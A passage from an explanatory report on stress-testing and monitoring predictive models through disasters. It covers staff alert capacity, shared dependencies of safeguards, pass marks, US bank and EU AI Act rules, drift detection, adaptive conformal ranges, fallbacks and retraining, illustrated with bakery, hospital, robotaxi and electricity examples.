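A model can pass all these tests and still cause harm if staff can't keep up with checking its output. The team should first work out how many alerts staff could check in a crisis. On the invented hospital ward, nurses could check four a day during the first wave, so with 40 patients they could keep up only if the model flagged no more than 10% of them a day. The team can then compare this limit with the share the model flagged in the simulated crisis.

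Such a calculation assumes that staff work at their usual speed, which only a drill can check. In a drill, the organisation sends simulated requests to the real staff at the rate expected in a crisis and records how long each answer takes. The drill has to last long enough to show the worst delays, since the wait in the invented robotaxi queue kept growing for as long as the surge lasted. Someone should also call the emergency hotline during the drill, because testing it on another day would not reveal that one surge can overwhelm both the hotline and the remote staff.

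The organisation then needs to know which safeguards would fail together. A simple way to find out is to list what each one depends on:

| | Needs power | Needs the bridge open | Needs recent till records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery's model | Yes | No | No |
| The baker, who corrects odd forecasts | No | Yes | No |
| The old rule, based on the previous weekday's sales | No | No | Yes |

If a flood only cuts the power, the baker can still decide how much to bake. But if it also closes the bridge, the bakery loses both the model and the baker. The old rule doesn't run on electricity, but the till that supplies its sales figure does. After a day without power, the rule has no figure to use. The bakery could solve this by writing down the day's sales on paper. As with Arkema's refrigeration, the test should count a safeguard only if it would still work in the scenario.

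A list can miss dependencies that nobody knows about. To find them, the bakery could switch off the computer on a quiet day and ask a junior employee to plan the baking while the baker stays at home. For a hospital or a robotaxi company, such a drill could be dangerous, so an experienced person must be ready to step in. Outside agencies may also need to take part. San Francisco asked for joint exercises with robotaxi companies because its dispatchers and firefighters have to deal with stopped cars.

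Organisations with several models should run them all on the same scenario. Suppose a hospital has three models that warn about sepsis, falls and kidney failure. In a simulated epidemic, each produces 20 extra alerts per shift, and the nurses can handle 40 extra alerts in total. Each model passes when the hospital tests it alone, but together they produce 60. A company that buys electricity for several regions should also test its forecasts together, because errors in the same direction add up.

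### Setting pass marks that lead to decisions

A team should write down its pass marks before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieves. It should also write down what it will do if the model misses a mark such as "an error below 10%".

The most useful comparison is between the model and its fallback, which is the simpler rule, model or manual procedure that the organisation would use instead. The test must run both on the same scenario and should measure the harm their errors cause, not just the size of those errors. If the bakery considers a missing loaf three times as bad as a wasted one, a forecast that is 20 loaves too low is worse than one that is 50 too high.

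The bakery's results would lead to different decisions in different floods:

| Scenario, over five weekdays | Model | Old rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices closed | 300 loaves wasted | 60 loaves wasted | Switch to the rule as soon as the offices close |
| The week after a flour shortage | No customers without bread | 200 customers without bread | Keep the model, and don't retrain it on the shortage |

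The bakery should therefore record which method to use in each situation and how staff will recognise that situation, rather than simply approving or rejecting the model.

A lender or hospital can set a limit on the average error for its worst-off customers or patients. In the example with four segments, every group of at least 18% of customers had an average error of at most 10%. If the organisation has promised the same limit to any group that makes up 10% of its customers, the model doesn't meet it. The organisation could then improve the model, send the difficult cases to a person, or decide not to use the model for them.

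Regulators sometimes set the pass mark for a stress test. For example, a robotaxi company can run a drill to check whether it meets California's new time limits for answering emergency crews and directing its cars out of a closed area.

The organisation has to repeat the tests when the system changes. Retraining can change a model's weaknesses, and a growing fleet sends more requests to the same number of remote staff. In the robotaxi example, doubling the fleet to 2,000 cars without hiring more remote staff would double the ordinary requests to eight a minute. The staff would then have no spare capacity, so even a very small outage would start a queue.

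### What bank supervisors and AI law require

As of December 2026, neither the main US guidance on bank models nor the European Union's AI Act requires a lender to test a credit model against a disaster.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, took effect on 17 April. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit scoring models.

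The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning models but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

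The guidance mentions testing a model on data from a different period, comparing alternative assumptions and checking data quality. Testing on held-out data from a crisis would fit the first, but the guidance doesn't mention stress tests or require any particular scenario. Large American banks undergo stress tests of their capital, but these check whether a bank could survive a severe recession, not whether its credit model would remain accurate in one.

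The guidance also advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods, and of anything else that could affect several models at once. This supports testing models together. The guidance allows for urgent cases in which a bank must use a model before checking it fully, and says the bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. This could easily happen in a crisis, if the bank's usual model has failed and the replacement is new.

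The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, includes medical devices in that category.

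According to Secure Privacy, the postponed duties cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. A developer could use stress tests as evidence for several of these. For example, a crisis hold-out would help identify risks, and a drill would show whether the people assigned to oversee the system could do so during a surge.

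## Detecting the shift and falling back while the disaster lasts

Stress tests help a team prepare, but once a disaster starts, staff need to know whether the model is failing, often before outcomes arrive. In the meantime, they can watch the model's inputs and outputs, such as the share of missing values, the time of the last sensor reading, the average prediction and the number of alerts. They can also count how often people overrule the model.

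### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to compare old and new inputs, especially in lending. An analyst divides an input into bins, such as age groups, and calculates

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

where p is a bin's share of the old records and q is its share of the new ones. The index is zero if the shares are the same. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

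Suppose 90% of the days in the invented bakery's records are dry and 10% are wet, but during a stormy month 60% are dry and 40% are wet. The dry days contribute (0.6 − 0.9) × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.12 and the wet days contribute (0.4 − 0.1) × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.42. The index is 0.54, more than twice the usual alarm level.

If a bin is empty in one set of records but not the other, the index is infinite. This can easily happen in a disaster that produces values nobody has seen before, so the analyst may have to merge bins.

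The customary levels are also the same regardless of sample size. When nothing has changed and the old data set is large, chance alone produces an average index of about (k − 1)/n, where k is the number of bins and n is the number of new records. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring 14 inputs that did not change, with an alarm level of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Staff on a small hospital ward that used this index daily would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

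Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. The false-alarm rate seems too low, because even a single daily test at the usual 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Another standard test, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised false alarms but missed nearly all the shifts at its default settings.

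### Harmless alarms and silent failures

The bakery's index of 0.54 doesn't show whether its forecasts are wrong, because the model errs on wet weekends but not on wet weekdays. When the flood closes the offices during a month with ordinary weather, the index stays at zero even though the weekday forecasts are far too high.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. When COVID-19 shifted the inputs, their detector picked up the change after a delay, but the model's average ranking accuracy across 14 diagnoses barely changed. That average could still hide a decline for one disease. When the researchers simulated a rise in the share of male patients, the detector raised an alarm with 4,000 images if the rise was large enough, but never with 500.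 A small provider could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested detectors on artificial data in which the type of change was known. A detector that used only inputs missed every concept shift. Detectors that tracked the model's errors caught many of the concept shifts, but they also raised alarms when only the mix of inputs had changed, and some raised alarms when nothing had changed. Oda's own detector uses both inputs and labels to tell the two kinds of shift apart. It raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. But it needs labels to detect concept shift, and when they arrived 1,000 records late, the alarm did too.

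Knowing the type of shift can prevent wasted work. In one of Oda's tests, retraining after a concept shift raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. After a covariate shift, retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate the model's current accuracy directly. One reweights old labelled records to match the new mix of inputs. Another uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right in 95% of the cases where it is confident and 60% of those where it is unsure. If it is confident in 80% of cases, its expected accuracy is

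0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

If a disaster reduces the share of confident cases to 30%, the estimate falls to 70.5%.

Leest and colleagues point out that such estimates usually assume the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Concept shift breaks this assumption. While the offices are closed, the bakery's estimated error on dry weekdays would still be zero. The confidence method also works only if the model is right as often as before at each level of confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that a model's biases grow when the data shift, which distorts any estimate based only on that model's outputs. Comparing the model's answers with those of a second, general-purpose model improved the estimates in the paper's tests, but a new disease could mislead both models.

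Methods for estimating a deployed model's performance differ widely in accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such methods on medical images. In one test on heart images with artificial shifts, an uncorrected estimate based on the model's confidence was off by an average of 15.1 percentage points, while the best methods were off by about 3. Artificial changes to an image normally don't change the correct answer, so this test provides little evidence about how the methods perform under concept shift.

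Where outcomes are available, checking a small random sample of cases is often safer. If staff check 100 cases and the model is right in 70, its true accuracy is probably between 61% and 79%. That range is narrow enough to show a fall from 90%, whatever the type of shift.

### Prediction ranges that widen after a miss

A forecaster can also give a range, such as 50 GW plus or minus 1.5 GW. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from past errors. If 90% of past errors were no larger than 1.5 GW, a range of ±1.5 GW should contain the true value about 90% of the time, provided that new errors resemble old ones. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) describes a case in which they did not. After Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement in October 2021, a 90% range fixed beforehand contained the true value on only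 51.5% of the next 400 days.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to adjust the range after every outcome:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.10, and aₜ is the working rate that sets the width of the current range. The term errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The range is wide enough to cover a share 1 − aₜ of past errors, so a miss makes the next range wider and a hit makes it slightly narrower.

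In an invented lockdown, every forecast is off by 2.5 GW. Of the errors before the lockdown, 90% were at most 1.5 GW, 94.5% at most 1.8 GW, 98.5% at most 2.4 GW and 99% at most 2.6 GW. For simplicity, the forecaster doesn't add the new errors to this record. With γ = 0.05, the first five days go as follows:

| Day | Working rate aₜ | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±1.5 GW | Miss |
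| 2 | 0.055 | ±1.8 GW | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | ±2.6 GW | Hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | ±2.4 GW | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited | Hit |

On day 5 the working rate is below zero, so the range is infinitely wide. It can't miss, but it is useless for scheduling power stations. A smaller step makes this less likely but slows the response. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the working rate would fall from 10% to 1% only after 20 misses in a row.

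Gibbs and Candès proved that after T forecasts, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, this limit is 181/T. It holds however the data change, but missing every one of the first 200 forecasts would still be within it. It guarantees a miss rate within five percentage points of the target only after 3,620 forecasts, which is about ten years of daily forecasts or 75 days of half-hourly ones. The guarantee therefore applies to the long-run average and allows a run of misses in the first days of a disaster. It also doesn't limit the miss rate under particular conditions. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) notes that ranges for electricity demand can have good average coverage and still miss when temperatures are extreme.

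Tests on data from real crises show improvement, though not full protection:

- Gibbs and Candès forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed ranges missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed near 90% coverage. They averaged coverage over two years, so the result doesn't show how the method did in the first days.
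- Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, used a related method to correct forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten bad weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the original 80% ranges contained the true number twice and the corrected ones seven times. The correction also learned from forecasting errors in other states, many of which had their winter wave at about the same time.
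- Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, found that no single model's ranges reached their target coverage after prices soared in September 2021. Adaptive ranges came closer but still fell short, and a weighted mix of adaptive forecasts did best.

Adaptive ranges can also become wider than necessary. In simulations of a sudden shift, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that the standard adaptive methods recovered mainly by widening every range, even for cases that were still easy to predict.

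If forecasters know when a break happened, they can discard the old errors and start again. After a large simulated shift, Li found that this brought coverage within 3.5 percentage points of the 90% target on average by the 50th forecast. The best of five methods that were not given the date was still off by 5.2 points. But after real changes in central bank policy, which were smaller, restarting did worse than all five. Discarding old errors therefore makes sense only when the change is clearly large.

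Late outcomes slow any such method down. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that if each outcome arrives five steps after the forecast, the method behaves like five separate sequences that take turns, each correcting itself only once every five steps. For loans that may take two years to default, the correction would come too late to help.

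### From an alarm to a decision

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how likely a harmful shift was beforehand. Suppose one day in 200 has a harmful shift, and the detector raises an alarm on 90% of those days and on 5% of all others. In 1,000 days it raises about 4.5 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only 8% are correct. On the first day of a lockdown, however, staff might reasonably put the chance of a harmful shift at 50% before looking at the detector. An alarm then raises that chance to 95%. Most unrelated disasters are in the news, so staff should take the news into account when they judge an alarm.

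They also need to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of keeping a model that has failed and C the cost of replacing one that still works. Replacing the model is worthwhile if the probability that it has failed is greater than

C / (C + L).

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. An alarm on an ordinary day falls just below this threshold, so staff should check a sample of outcomes before acting. During a lockdown, they should act immediately.

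There are five main responses:

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | Recent outcomes show normal errors, or the fallback would do worse | The bakery's extra wet days are all weekdays |
| Correct it by hand | The error has a steady size and direction, outcomes arrive quickly, and an expert has time | Electricity forecasters lower forecasts that keep turning out too high |
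| Limit its authority | Only some cases are affected, or the ranking is sound but the cut-off is wrong | A lender still ranks applicants by score, but a person decides the borderline cases |
| Switch to the fallback | The fallback has done better on recent outcomes or in a similar stress test | The baker uses the previous weekday's sales |
| Stop | Errors could do serious harm, no adequate fallback exists, and stopping is safe | A robotaxi company accepts no new passengers and parks its cars off the road |

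Correcting forecasts by hand has the weakest safeguards, because an expert can make a good forecast worse. Staff should record both the original and the corrected forecast to see later which was closer. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was for the robotaxis in San Francisco.

A false alarm takes time to investigate, and it may lead the organisation to replace a good model with a worse fallback or pay for labels it doesn't need. Staff may also take the next alarm less seriously. But when harm can occur within minutes, waiting for certainty is usually the worse mistake. The organisation should decide in advance who may switch the model off and who takes over if that person is unreachable.

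The switch can also be gradual. *TrustMix* (2026) describes moving a model's predictions towards a chosen fallback as the inputs become less like the training data. In a simplified version, if the bakery's model forecasts 100 loaves, the fallback forecasts 40 and the model's forecast gets a quarter of the weight, the bakery bakes 55. This avoids a sudden jump, but the weight depends on how unusual the inputs look. If the offices were closed on an ordinary dry weekday, the inputs would look normal and the model would keep almost all its weight.

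### A fallback that doesn't fail with the model

A fallback is useful only if it still works during the disaster, so it should not depend on the same data feed, staff or power supply as the model. The simple rules that many American lenders adopted in the pandemic did not meet this condition, because they relied on credit scores that forbearance had raised.

The payment company Trustly designed its fraud checks to avoid some of these problems. It depends on data from thousands of banks, any of which may stop responding. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe three layers of protection:

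1. If a group of inputs is missing, the system uses a model that Trustly trained without that group.
2. If a model responds too slowly, the system can ask it again or use another one, as long as there is time before the payment decision is due.
3. If none of the models responds, a small model inside the main application makes the decision.

On a measure of how well the models find fraud, Trustly's fallbacks for missing data scored up to about 9% lower than its main model, and its small built-in model scored 58% lower. Trustly uses the built-in model for fewer than one in ten million decisions, so its weakness rarely matters in ordinary times, but it could matter much more in a disaster. These figures come from the company itself. The design protects against missing data and failed model servers, but not against a power cut that also stops the main application.

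Preparing for every combination of missing data quickly becomes impractical as the number of input groups grows. There are six ways to lose some but not all of three groups, and 1,022 ways with ten. It makes more sense to prepare for the combinations that a single event could cause.

### When to retrain and when to return control

Retraining too early can do as much harm as waiting. The team first needs enough outcomes from the new conditions and evidence that the disaster has not hidden or altered them. Until then, it can use the few new labels to measure the old model's accuracy. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes some labels random. A few labels are enough to estimate the old model's accuracy because it is a single number, but a new model trained on them might fit a pattern to the random ones.

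Waiting to retrain also has drawbacks. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) describes models trained before the pandemic and tested on visits after it. The researchers had only one year of later data, too little for retraining, and no single model performed best. They recommend retraining as soon as a hospital has enough new data.

In the Toronto hospital simulation, Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model after a detected shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Training on the previous 60 days, which left time for outcomes to arrive, worked best, and longer periods made the model worse. The 60-day period suits one kind of prediction at seven hospitals, and each organisation has to find its own. Where outcomes arrive quickly, an organisation can adjust its model after each one, as Obst and colleagues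 did with a Kalman filter for French electricity.

Before staff rely on a model again, they should run it alongside the fallback without letting it affect decisions, and compare both with the outcomes. A few good days aren't enough, because a model that is no better than the fallback still has a 1 in 32 chance of beating it five days in a row. It also helps to require stronger evidence for returning to the model than for leaving it, since otherwise staff could end up switching back and forth every few days. The bakery might switch to its old rule after two bad forecasts but return to the model only after the model has done better than the rule on at least eight of ten days.

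Control can also return in stages, starting with the places or cases where conditions are normal again. Waymo did this when it resumed service everywhere except where the power was still out. Staff should first make sure the data feeds are current, because a restored feed may deliver old readings before new ones.

### What to do with the crisis data

After a disaster, the team has to decide how future models should use the data from it. The bakery might have records of 100 ordinary dry weekdays, with 100 customers each, and 25 dry weekdays with the offices closed, with 40 customers each. If a simple model forecasts the average, the choice has these effects:

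| Choice | Forecast for an ordinary day | Forecast for the next closure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the closure days unchanged | 88 | 88 |
| Count each one as 1/25 of a day | 99 | 99 |
| Flag them with an "offices closed" input | 100 | 40 |
| Drop them | 100 | 100 |

Keeping the data unchanged is reasonable if the new conditions are likely to last or the model can adapt quickly. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) trained French electricity models on 2018 to 2022, including the pandemic and the start of the energy crisis, and tested them on 2023 and early 2024 with Kalman adaptation. The results show that this approach is workable, but not that including the crisis years helped. In medicine, keeping such data unchanged can be dangerous. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* warns that a model trained on COVID-19 patients from before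 vaccination would greatly overestimate the risk of death once vaccines were common.

Down-weighting suits a brief disturbance. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) describes economic models that treat the extreme figures of 2020 as temporary spikes, with a standard deviation up to 20 times the usual one. An observation's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its standard deviation, so a figure with five times the usual standard deviation counts 1/25 as much. The model can estimate which figures are outliers, so nobody has to specify the dates by hand, but it learns little about forecasting the next crisis.

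Flagging keeps the most information, because the model can learn separate patterns for normal and crisis conditions. It requires enough crisis data to learn from, and someone has to know when the flag applies, both in the old records and in future ones. The age-period-cohort method for loans is a more elaborate version that estimates an effect for every month.

Dropping the data collected during the disaster can work well at first. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) cites research in which economic forecasts made shortly after the outbreak were better when the model used only earlier data. The paper cautions, however, that this "cannot be a sustained solution". The older data eventually become outdated, and the gap in the records grows as long as the disruption continues.

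None of these choices corrects masked labels, such as the bakery's sales during the flour shortage. The team should treat those outcomes as unknown or estimate them from other evidence. It should also keep the original records, whatever it decides about training, because they will be its best material for the next stress test.
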